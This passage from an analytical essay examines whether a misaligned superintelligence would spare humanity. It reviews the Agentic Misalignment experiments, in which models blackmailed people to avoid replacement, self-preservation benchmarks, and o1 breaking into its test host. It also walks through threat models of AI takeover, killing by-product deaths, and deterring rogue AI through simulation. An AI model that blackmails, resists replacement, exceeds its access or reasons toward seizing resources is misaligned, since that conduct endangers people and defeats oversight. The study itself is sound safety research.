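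This is at most indirect evidence of how AI models value human lives. A system could prefer polished prose and still care a great deal about the person who wrote the clumsier version. But its preference could also leave that person without work, and its concern for people would help only if it noticed the effect.

### Scenarios that set a model's goal against a person

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a report on experiments in which language models acted with considerable autonomy inside fictional companies. The experimenters placed an obstacle in the way of the model's goal and gave the model a way to remove it at a person's expense. In some scenarios, for instance, the model could use blackmail to try to prevent an imminent event, such as its own replacement. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints the main finding that models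 from every major provider Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to do harm, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death.

Anthropic attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning and ruled out confusion or error. That is a strong reading, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what caused its action, and a model trained on many stories may have been continuing a familiar plot.

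Critics also object that the scenarios are contrived. The experimenters decided what the model knew, what threatened its goal and which options it had. The rate of harm in these scenarios is therefore a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use, where conflicts are rarer and models have more options. The results are better evidence that safety training had not ruled out the behaviour. This matters because a superintelligence might encounter or create situations its developers never tested.

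A model that chose its goal over someone's life might still place some value on that life. In the inequality, *v* could be above zero but too small to outweigh the model's gain. To measure *v*, experimenters would need to vary the stakes on both sides and find the point where the model's choice changed, much as they did for the exchange rates. Whether a slight concern would be enough to spare humanity is a separate question.

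Researchers have since built larger tests of such conflicts. *ManagerBench* (2025) examines how autonomous models trade off safety against practical goals, and *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) focuses on self-preservation. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) gives a model a role, a situation and two possible strategies. The model writes the "superficial" thoughts it would show to users and the "true inner thoughts" it would keep to itself, and makes a final choice for each. An evaluator counts the response as self-preserving if either choice includes a step to keep the model in existence.

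Comparing a model's public and private answers might reveal behaviour that a single answer would not. But it also encourages the model to write a character with something to hide, and the two-choice format has the same problems as the exchange-rate experiments. Tests of self-preservation are also hard to interpret, because a model that resists being switched off may only be trying to finish the task someone gave it. The difference might not matter much to a person standing in its way, but developers would need to know the cause to fix the behaviour.

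### Whether stated preferences predict behaviour

Stated choices are easy to collect and can reveal a consistent pattern that nobody intended, but they are a poor substitute for watching what a model does. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose actions with uncertain outcomes, and inferred from these choices how the models traded one kind of outcome against another. The inferred preferences described later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. For example, a medical system might rate a missed cancer as a hundred times worse than a false alarm, but order scans as if it were only five times worse.

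*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether a model's preferences about outcomes, including the number of lives saved, would affect the quality of its work. Judges compared work linked to an outcome the model ranked high with work linked to one it ranked low, without knowing which was which. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in ties, and the models did not do better work for the outcomes they preferred. Indifference probably doesn't explain this, because the gaps in fitted utility between the outcomes were large. The models might not have believed that anyone's life depended on their work, or they might do equally good work whatever is at stake. Still, the result makes it harder to treat the fitted utilities as goals that a model pursues.

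The rankings in that experiment also differed from GPT-4o's. In one of them, saving 1,000 Christians came first among the religious groups. Stated values can differ between models, and developers can change them on purpose. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. This is encouraging for correcting biased rankings, but another short course of training might change the values again, and nobody has shown that the new answers would determine how a much more capable system behaves.

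*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) points out that people's stated and revealed preferences often differ too, and that a model does not necessarily hold the preferences found in its text. Scenarios come closer to showing how a model would act, and they let researchers give it an opportunity to do harm that nobody would give it in real life. But the model may realise it is in a test and behave differently outside one.

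Deployment removes that doubt, because the consequences are real. When Anthropic published its report in 2025, it knew of no case of agentic misalignment in real use, but that covered only the systems of the time and the cases someone had noticed. Good behaviour in deployment also does not show that a model cares about people. A capable model that gave their welfare no weight might behave well too, because developers can retrain or withdraw a model that harms people, and for now AI systems need people to run the data centres and power stations.

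## Why an indifferent AI might destroy humanity, and whether it would leave Earth instead

Both of those reasons for good behaviour would disappear once an AI no longer needed people and they could no longer retrain it or switch it off. This alone doesn't show that it would harm anyone, because indifference leads to extinction only if the AI has something to gain. Most of us are indifferent to the moss on a neighbour's roof, and we leave it alone because we would gain nothing by scraping it off.

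Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, explains what it might gain in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). His argument has roughly five premises:

1. The AI gives human welfare no final value.
2. It can achieve its goals better with more resources.
3. Taking what humans live on, such as land, sunlight and living matter, would bring it more than the taking would cost.
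4. It is able to take these things.
5. Nothing else outweighs the gain, such as a use for humans or a fear of how they might respond.

If all five premises are true, the AI takes what people need to live, and they die. Soares thinks developers are not on track to make an AI care about people, but here he argues only about what would happen if they fail, which makes the first premise a condition. In terms of the inequality, the first premise sets *v* to zero, the third and fourth make *c* greater than zero, and the fifth requires *b* to be smaller than *c*.

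An AI wouldn't need to hate people to destroy them. Soares quotes MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that people "are made of atoms which it can use for something else". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) agrees that a catastrophe requires neither hostility nor consciousness, but adds that a capable AI won't necessarily seek power.

In response to the objection that people haven't killed all the cows, Soares says we keep them because we can't yet turn the same matter into anything more useful to us. The number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, and those that remain are alive largely because some people like them, so *v* is above zero for those horses.

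### Whether most goals call for more resources

The second premise relies on the instrumental convergence thesis. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests this claim with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. A function *D* gives each possible world *W* a score for how well it satisfies her. The expected utility of an act *A* is then

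EU(*A*) = Σ *D*(*W*) · *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*),

where *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) is how likely Sia thinks *W* is if she does *A*. Gallow picks *D* at random, in such a way that we expect no world to score higher than any other and learning one world's score gives no information about the rest.

If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With more options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds that Sia has some biases, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. If the worlds' scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the expected utility of an act has standard deviation *σ*√(Σ *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*)²). That equals *σ* for an act with a certain result, but only about 0.71*σ* for an act that could lead to either of two worlds with equal probability, because the two scores partly average out. The certain act is therefore more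 likely to be the best of three, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three acts have 38%, 33% and 29% chances of being chosen.

Sia also tends to keep her options open. Suppose she is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and taking one ends the game. If her desires are random, there is only a one-in-ten chance that she wants the first prize most, so she will probably wait. Finally, she tends to preserve her current desires, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this.

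Keeping options open can mean risking survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with Russian roulette, so random desires would usually lead her to play. Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. If Sia wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her.

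Gallow's random desires are strange, though. Because each world's score is independent of the others, Sia might love a world with a million theorems and one butterfly, and hate the same world with two butterflies. An AI trained to prove theorems would presumably value worlds mostly by how many theorems they contained, and more processors would nearly always help it prove more. Gallow accepts that training might make an AI want to do its task, but he sets this aside to test the claim that catastrophe is the default whatever the AI wants. His result is a serious problem for that claim, but much less of one for an argument that begins with the goals developers are likely to produce.

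*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's point and suggests that some arguments about power-seeking may need technical assumptions about how the AI works. The strength of the convergence also matters. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) ranks the situations an agent could move into and considers how likely an agent with random goals is to choose the higher-ranked of two. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher one as the lower one, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it is certain to. A 51% chance of choosing the higher one would count as strict convergence, but would not justify predicting extinction.

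### Goals that are easily satisfied

An AI might also reach a point where more resources were of little use to it, unless its goal was insatiable, meaning that more resources would always bring substantial further value. Proving theorems is an insatiable goal, since there is always another theorem. Making a single paperclip doesn't seem insatiable, but Bostrom suggested that an AI with this goal might still take over the world to keep checking that the paperclip existed.

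In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that such reasoning depends heavily on takeover being easy. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure of its paperclip. Taking over the world could raise this by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the attempt had a 1% chance of ending with the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, the AI would do better to leave the world alone. But if success were practically guaranteed, even this tiny gain would be a reason to try.

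The AI's other motives might also hold it back. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a paperclip but also wants to spend the next week with their family. Taking over the world would keep them away from home for a month. This fits Heylighen's point that competing values limit one another.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from an AI having many values. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he argues that if training gives an AI a hundred goals, at least one will probably be insatiable, and one is enough to make it want all the energy it can get. This seems right if gathering energy conflicts little with the AI's other values. But those values might weigh against it, as the person's wish to be with their family did, so it matters what the other ninety-nine goals are.

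Yudkowsky also thinks developers would not settle for an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Training a system to solve harder problems tends to make it more persistent. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, which took a test that involved breaking into a program to retrieve a piece of text. A fault in the test kept the program from starting, so o1 found a way into the system running the test, started the program itself and had it print the text.

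This is good evidence of persistence, but the model had a goal it could complete, and it didn't go on to gather resources in case the text was wrong. A system could work very hard on each task and still have no use for a second planet. The point about developers' incentives is harder to answer, because only one company needs to want a more ambitious system. Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, if that were the easiest way to get its work done.

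### The energy in living things

Soares argues that living things are worth taking for their energy. He recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on the same area in a day, though he says he hasn't done the calculation for years.

Published estimates put all life on Earth at about 550 gigatonnes of carbon. Burning dry plant matter releases roughly 40 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon in it, so the whole biosphere holds about 2.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules, or 43 megajoules per square metre of the Earth's surface. Sunlight at ground level averages about 16 megajoules per square metre per day, so the biosphere holds about 2.7 days of sunlight, compared with Soares's figure of 10. His figure is closer for land alone. Most living matter is on land, and if all of it were, the average square metre of land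 would hold about nine days of sunlight.

An AI would gain little energy by burning life on Earth. Burning every living thing would yield as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in a day and a half, which the Sun gives off in about 60 millionths of a second. Human bodies make up only around a ten-thousandth of living matter, so burning them would yield less energy than the Earth receives from the Sun in 15 seconds.

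Soares replies that an indifferent AI would take the biosphere as well as the Sun if doing so yielded more energy than it used. Extra energy early on might let it launch probes sooner and reach galaxies that the universe's expansion would otherwise put out of range.

The third premise is therefore probably true for an AI whose robots take few enough resources to build and run, though some of the biosphere, such as bacteria deep underground, might never be worth collecting. The land and sunlight that people use are a better reason to accept the premise than their bodies. Every year the Earth receives about 250 times as much energy from the Sun as its living things contain, and an AI that covered the farmland with solar panels would starve people even if it never harmed them directly. Still, an AI with access to the rest of the solar system would gain so little from the Earth that even a weak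 reason not to take it could change its decision.

### Harm as a by-product of industry

An AI might also kill people by building factories without regard for their effects on the planet. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on Soares's post that he found this more plausible than an AI enclosing the Sun. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists ways industrial expansion could kill people by default, including boiling the oceans, and distinguishes them from killing people to gain or keep power.

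Waste heat from an AI's industry could boil the oceans. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount into space. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a planet 10°C warmer would radiate about 17% more, an extra 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts. That is about a thousand times the power people use today. Suppose an AI's industry began at today's scale, ran on nuclear fusion and doubled every year. If we ignore greenhouse gases and other feedbacks, its waste heat would warm the planet by 10°C after ten years, and about four more doublings would bring the surface close to the boiling point of water.

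An AI could keep the Earth habitable by moving its industry into space sooner. Christiano guessed that this would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, and that views like MIRI's implied a delay of hours or days. In the long run, the delay would lose the AI almost nothing. He estimated the total gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources.

A short delay could matter much more if several AIs were competing. An AI that expanded a few days faster than its rivals might end up with a much larger share of the resources, even though the AIs as a group would gain nothing from hurrying. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because a single AI could probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the AI has less reason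 to rush but also nobody to stop it. Rivalry wouldn't necessarily protect people either, since the colonial powers often fought one another and still conquered most of the places they reached.

Explaining how everyone would die is harder than explaining how billions would. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and can adapt, so anyone predicting extinction has to show why adaptation would fail. A single industrial disaster would probably leave survivors somewhere, but no one would survive if industry kept growing until the oceans boiled.

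### Preventing humans from building a rival

Soares thinks an AI would have another reason to kill people, even if it had no use for the resources they live on. Humans who had built one superintelligence might build a second, which could threaten the first. He argues that killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them all well enough to prevent this, especially since they would try to evade it.

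Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about advanced AI, replied that an AI civilisation would need very little of its resources to guard people. It could give every person several superintelligent guards, whose energy use wouldn't be large compared with that of the person's own body, and the guards could also look after the place where people lived. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If each person's guards together used the same amount, guarding eight billion people would take 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. The AI might not need to guard everyone, because it could destroy the factories that make advanced chips and stop people from rebuilding them, leaving the population alive with no practical way to train a rival.

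This reply works well for an AI already far more powerful than humanity. Christiano thought a weaker AI might kill a great many people because it had no other reliable way to stop them from interfering, or to carry out threats it had made. The rival-AI motive would therefore be strongest during or soon after a takeover, when the AI was strong enough to kill people but not yet to ignore them.

### Whether an AI would have any reason to fight

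The researcher Matthew Barnett argues that an AI which doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them. If people are too slow and weak to compete with AI, they are no threat to it, so it would gain little by killing them. He compares the idea that it would kill them anyway to the idea that Jeff Bezos would rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his own position.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Barnett adds that a violent takeover has to be better for the AI than its best lawful alternative. An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, then sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. War is expensive and wasteful, and an AI that lost might be shut down for good. Other AIs would have their own reasons to resist, so Barnett expects any future war for control of the world to have both humans and AIs on each side. He also thinks the usual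 argument would wrongly predict that the rest of the world would violently disempower him, since almost nobody fully shares his values.

Erich Grunewald replied that the same considerations applied to Neanderthals. Attacking them was dangerous, they had every reason to fight back, and modern humans were divided among themselves, but the Neanderthals still went extinct, largely because of what modern humans did. Barnett accepted that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out this way but denied that it happens by default. He also doubted that Neanderthals were much less intelligent than modern humans.

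Barnett's argument about human weakness answers the rival-AI motive better than it answers the argument about resources. A developer can drain a marsh for its land without fearing the frogs. As an AI becomes more powerful, people threaten it less, but they also become easier to push aside, and their land is worth as much as before. Barnett's argument about war is strongest when AIs are powerful enough to matter but could still lose. Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI with only a moderate chance of success has to weigh how bad failure would be and how good its peaceful options are. An AI that was sure to win could skip most of this weighing, and Soares's fourth premise describes such an AI.

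### Leaving Earth

An AI might get its resources elsewhere. An article on the website Uproxx argues that an AI which saw humans as a threat would run away from them, because trying to kill them all would be difficult and likely to fail. Satellites are cheap and well tested. An AI could get electricity from solar panels and materials from asteroids, and it wouldn't need food or oxygen. People would also be less likely to bother it in space, where they could hardly survive.

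Nearly all of the Sun's energy misses the Earth. From the Sun, the Earth looks like a disc of radius *R* on a sphere whose radius is the distance *d* between them, so the share it intercepts is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)².

The Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI in space could collect about two billion times as much sunlight as reaches the Earth.

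Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare the Earth, even though the Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. Some people conclude from the same fraction that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would mean giving up 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had a fortune of about $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to. Even if he spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and a gift to you would probably not be among them.

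The analogy shows that being rich doesn't give an AI a reason to be generous. It also shows how little the AI would lose by sparing the Earth, so even slight concern for people might lead it to do so if it had no other reason not to.

Soares says that the Earth would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun, but this depends on what happens to the energy. If the collectors were closer to the Sun than the Earth is, and radiated their waste heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy as before. But the energy would arrive as infrared, which plants can't use for photosynthesis, so crops would fail even though the Earth kept at least some of its warmth.

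An AI that went into space for materials would also have reason to come back. The Earth contains about half of all the rock in the inner solar system, and roughly 2,500 times as much as the whole asteroid belt. The AI would have to lift this material out of the Earth's gravity, so it would probably start with asteroids and small moons. But it could mine the Earth as well, and an AI with an insatiable goal might leave the Earth alone only while other places were easier to mine.

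Unlike a person, an AI could also send a copy of itself to the asteroids and keep another running in every data centre on Earth. Even if every copy left, people would still have the knowledge and equipment that produced it, and the company that lost its AI would probably build a replacement, as Yudkowsky expects OpenAI would do if its AI went to the woods. The replacement might not want to leave. An AI worried about rivals would therefore have a reason to stay, or at least to disable human computing before it left.

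Departure would protect people best if the AI's goals were modest enough for it to settle somewhere distant and stop expanding, and if whatever people built next did the same. The AI would also have to leave without doing much damage. To start an industry in space, it would first need mines, factories and launch sites on Earth, and if it were racing others to the asteroids, it would have little reason to keep those sites clean.

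## How much concern would be enough to spare humanity

Even an AI that stayed near the Earth and wanted everything in reach would gain very little by killing people. Christiano estimated the gain at between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argued that the outcome therefore depends mainly on whether the AI cares about people even slightly. In the inequality, *c* is so close to zero that a tiny positive *v* would outweigh it, but a tiny dislike of people could equally lead the AI to kill them.

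The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is about $100 and a billionth is about $100,000. Humanity spends more than $100 a year on many things it barely cares about. Christiano's examples include treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He could see a chance as low as 50% that an AI would care a little, but not as low as 10%. Soares replied that his post covered only an AI with no concern at all.

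An AI that spared people would lose mainly by setting out for other galaxies later. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach as the universe expands. That is one part in five billion of everything the AI could reach, so a month's delay would lose it about one part in 60 billion. Matolcsi thinks a year's delay might lose it up to one part in a hundred million if other civilisations are expanding towards us and would claim some of that territory first.

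### An intact Earth, a shelter or a copy

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares three ways of keeping people alive. Leaving the Earth intact would use the most, though Greenblatt thinks it would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in a shelter would use less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, known as uploading, might use only a trillionth.

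An AI that cared very slightly might choose whichever of these takes the fewest resources. Greenblatt doesn't count uploading as death if people agree to it, or would agree on reflection. He does count uploading people against their will as death, and also changing them into very different people without their informed consent. Soares thinks most people would say they had died if industry destroyed their bodies, even if a copy of them ran somewhere later. Two people could therefore expect the same future and give very different probabilities of extinction.

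### Greenblatt's estimates

In 2025, Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, humanity would have about a 25% chance of going extinct, and about 50% of people would die on average. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he explains enough of his reasoning for others to check which assumptions matter. He considers three causes of death: the AI's industry, the takeover itself, and an AI that actively wants to kill or alter people.

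For industry, the calculation runs as follows:

1. There is perhaps an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because it cares or because someone else would reward it.
2. If it has such a motive, there is a 20% chance that the motive isn't enough. This gives 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly a 70% chance that slight motivation exists and suffices.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is much larger, above one part in a thousand. This lowers the 20% to about 15%, and 0.85 × 0.85 is about 72%.
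4. The AI might not want to expand its industry quickly at all, which raises the figure a little further, to about 75%.

That leaves a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction. Greenblatt expects industry to kill about 30% of people on average across all outcomes. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points, other cases with many deaths about 7, and cases with fewer deaths about 7.

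The AI might also kill people to win or keep power, and other AIs might kill many in failed takeover attempts, for example by releasing a pandemic. Greenblatt thinks the takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. If industry doesn't cause extinction, he guesses that the takeover would kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Finally, an AI might want specific outcomes that are bad for people, because humans feature so heavily in its training. He estimates an 8% chance that this causes many deaths, including a 4% chance that it causes extinction.

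| Cause | Chance of extinction | Average share killed if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 16% |
| Winning and keeping power | 5% | 21% |
| Wanting to kill or alter people | 4% | 4% |
| All three | about 25% | about 35% |

Greenblatt gives only the bottom figure in the right-hand column. The others follow from his estimates if we assume that an AI that wanted to kill many people would kill nearly all of them. The total is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

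The result depends most on the 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight reason to spare people. A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Using that figure instead lowers the chance that a slight motivation exists and is enough from about 70% to about 10%, and industry would then probably kill most people.

### Whether an AI would care even slightly

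Christiano's main evidence is that humans, the only highly intelligent species we know, care a little about weaker creatures. He thinks humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources on protecting what such creatures want, which is a million times more than a trillionth. This concern is a by-product of evolution, and it is so slight that it hinders survival and reproduction too little for natural selection to remove it. Developers train AI on the writing of people who are often kind, and reward it for treating users well. Christiano thinks this training is at least as likely as evolution to produce some kindness.

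As Christiano understands Yudkowsky's reply, human kindness depended on many accidents that an AI's history wouldn't include, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano answers that if so many different things can produce kindness, an AI's history will probably include some others that do. He finds a different objection stronger. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors weren't intelligent enough to notice every case in which kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. Training could then remove its kindness wherever kindness was a handicap. This problem would matter less if kindness helped the AI do well in training, as it often does now, and more if developers trained it for conflict or ruthless competition.

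*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) collects much of this exchange and adds new replies. One contributor points out that people spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but far more on producing meat, cheese and eggs, and their slight concern for chickens has not kept them from caging the birds. Christiano would presumably answer that people gain a lot from farming, while an AI would gain almost nothing from killing humans. That answer holds only if the AI has no profitable but unpleasant use for humans.

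Soares's main objection is that an AI could care about people in a way that did them little good. He thinks that if humans met a young alien species, they would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted. An AI might similarly prefer an altered version of humanity that fitted better with its other values. Or it might grant people's wishes so freely that only the most careful survived. Christiano replied that people normally change their approach when the person they are trying to help hates it, and that an AI needn't solve moral philosophy to notice that people don't want to die. After the exchange, Soares was somewhat more inclined to think that an AI might keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

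Another contributor to the same discussion doubts that kindness works well without pressure from those who receive it. Modern ways of caring for people developed over thousands of years, as those who received bad care complained and often had the power to make others listen. The contributor thinks a medieval person with superhuman power would probably make their loved ones miserable, however much they loved them. After a takeover, people could still complain, but the AI would listen only if it already wanted to. Christiano's reply applies to an AI that cares about what people say they want, but one that cared about its own idea of human happiness might ignore them.

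Contributors to the discussion also note that people have ranged from Gandhi to Hitler, and that a language model can imitate either. But several think that the type of AI that developers are now building is much more likely to be slightly kind than a mind picked at random. This seems right, though it supports Christiano's 50% better than Greenblatt's 85%, unless outside rewards account for much of the difference.

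### Why slight concern might not be enough

An AI that cares slightly about people might not give them even a small share of its resources. The reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it can use. To this AI, eight billion human lives are worth as much as eight million stars. If three galaxies become unreachable each year and each contains 100 billion stars, the AI would lose that many stars in about 14 minutes of delay. It therefore wouldn't wait a month to spare everyone, although the reader treats its level of concern as enough to save people.

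Christiano's argument works best for an AI that sets aside a fraction of its resources for people, as someone might give 1% of their income to charity. An AI with an insatiable goal that placed a fixed value on each human life would care relatively less about people the more of the universe it could reach.

An impatient AI would also lose more by delaying. If it valued each year 5% less than the one before, as an investor might, it would lose about 0.4% of everything it hoped to gain by waiting a month, which is about four million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also be less likely to take over, because much of what it wanted would lose value before the takeover was complete, and because it would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

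A race between AIs could make delay more harmful to each of them, as Christiano noted. It could also change what AIs care about. In the collected replies, one contributor imagines AIs building new AIs for many generations. Those that give up a little speed to protect people would tend to be outcompeted by those that don't, until hardly any concern was left. The AIs could avoid this if they learned early to make binding agreements with one another. A single AI might also gain such a lead that competition stopped. A patient AI might do whatever won the race and act on its concern later, but people might be dead by then.

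The AI might also never get around to sparing people. Human organisations are bad at pursuing small goals that take few resources but are unrelated to their main work, and Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would be too. Another contributor goes further, claiming that working out how much sunlight to leave for humanity would take more computing than the sunlight is worth. This is hard to believe, since the Earth absorbs several thousand times as much power from sunlight as people now use.

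### Few deaths or extinction

John Clark Levin thinks highly of Greenblatt's work but considers the middle of Greenblatt's range unlikely. He gives four reasons for expecting superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone.

Levin argues that if people saw the oceans starting to boil, they would resist desperately, and would either stop the AI in time or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die as a by-product while the rest lived on, the AI would have to care enough to disarm people without killing them, but not enough to avoid killing billions by accident. He also argues that societies resist damage until their defences fail and then suffer enormous losses, as happens when hospitals overflow in a pandemic. His third reason is that killing about half of humanity is a narrow range of the possible outcomes. Roughly half of fatal airliner accidents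 kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill an intermediate share such as 35% or 50%. Finally, Levin thinks that when current models defy people, it is usually because they have lapsed into a confused or malicious persona, so a rogue superintelligence might also behave irrationally and not calculate what it would have to give up to spare humans.

Levin puts a 29% chance on extinction or a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, 8% on superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% on it killing fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. If AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die. That matches his other figures if every takeover leads to one of the first two outcomes, those outcomes happen only through takeover, and the second kills half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4) / 37 is about 0.89. In that case, Levin is assuming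 that no takeover would kill fewer than 1% of people, while Greenblatt thinks one could.

His point about resistance is a good reason to doubt that people would passively accept a gradual industrial disaster. But resistance matters less if an AI can disarm people quickly, and Shulman's calculation about guards suggests that it could then hold them with very few resources. The airliner argument is weaker, because physics determines how a crash spreads its force through a cabin, whereas an AI could choose to leave particular places alone. Levin's evidence about irrational behaviour comes from systems that could not take over the world. A system that could would need to plan reliably at least until it won, though it might still have strange goals afterwards.

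### An AI that suspects it is in a simulation

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if it expected someone else to reward it. In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested deterring a rogue AI by making it doubt whether its world was real. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, develops this into a long open letter that he hopes future AIs will read. One of its arguments goes roughly like this:

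1. Advanced civilisations may run many simulations of the moment when a species builds its first powerful AI, so any AI that seems to be at that moment may be inside one. Turchin gives this a probability of at least 0.5.
2. The simulation may exist to test the AI's behaviour, with probability 0.1.
3. The test may be whether the AI harms its creators, also with probability 0.1.
4. The AI therefore has at least a 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5% chance of facing such a test, and whoever runs the test might switch it off if it fails.

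Turchin thinks that treating people well would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources, about 5,000 times less than the expected loss from a 0.5% chance of losing everything. But he chose the probabilities himself, and an AI would also have to consider simulators who wanted something else. It would also know that whoever wrote a letter making this argument had strong reason to do so even if it were false.

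Donald Hobson objected that an AI might care only about the real world. Such an AI should act as if its world is real, because nothing it does in a simulation would affect what it values. Turchin replied that simulators might release into the real world only those AIs that behaved well, and that other civilisations might be watching an AI that is already in the real world.

Matolcsi's version answers the objection more directly, because it rewards the AI in the real world. In it, humans somewhere build an aligned superintelligence and gain control of many galaxies. They simulate young AIs taking over worlds like ours, in enough detail that those AIs can't tell they are simulated. If a simulated AI leaves people free on their Earth and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the humans give it ten real planets to use for its own goals. If it harms people, or tries to find out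 whether it is in a simulation before changing its code, it gets at most a computer to run on.

An AI that took over our world would not know whether it was one of these. If *p* is its probability that it is, then by sparing people it gains ten planets with probability *p* and loses one with probability 1 − *p*. It should spare them if 10*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is above about 9%. It would later become sure that its world was real, but by then it would have bound itself to spare them. Matolcsi admits that the AI might find it difficult to bind itself reliably, since it would have to solve its own alignment problem.

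Soares had already criticized several simpler schemes, and Matolcsi answers three objections that Soares raised against a scheme similar to this one. The first is that humans might succeed too rarely to offer enough in return. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. A 20% estimate of our chance of success may only reflect our ignorance, so it doesn't mean that we succeed in a fifth of the branches. Success might require 75 coincidences, each with a 50% chance, and so happen in very few branches.

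We can work out how much this matters. Let *q* be the share of worlds in which humans succeed, *C* what sparing people costs an AI in a world where they fail, and *T* the total that each successful world pays to simulated AIs. An AI that values resources equally in every world gains from the arrangement if

*q* × *T* > (1 − *q*) × *C*.

If *C* is one planet and *q* is 20%, successful humans must give up more than 4 planets. If *q* is 1%, they must give up more than 99. But if success takes 75 coincidences, they must give up about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> planets, or roughly 25 for every star within reach. Running more simulations would not lower the total. Matolcsi's better reply is that the relevant worlds include all civilisations similar to ours, even those whose history diverged 200 years ago, and he doubts that success is so rare among them.

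Soares's second objection is that successful humans would not know whether to give the AI paperclips, gold obelisks or something else. Matolcsi answers that they could watch a simulated AI to find out what it wants. Soares also thinks they might prefer to spend the resources on themselves. Not everyone would have to contribute, however, and Matolcsi says he would if he lived to see such a future. He would give ten planets to an AI that left people free on Earth, but only two to one that killed everyone physically and ran copies of their minds.

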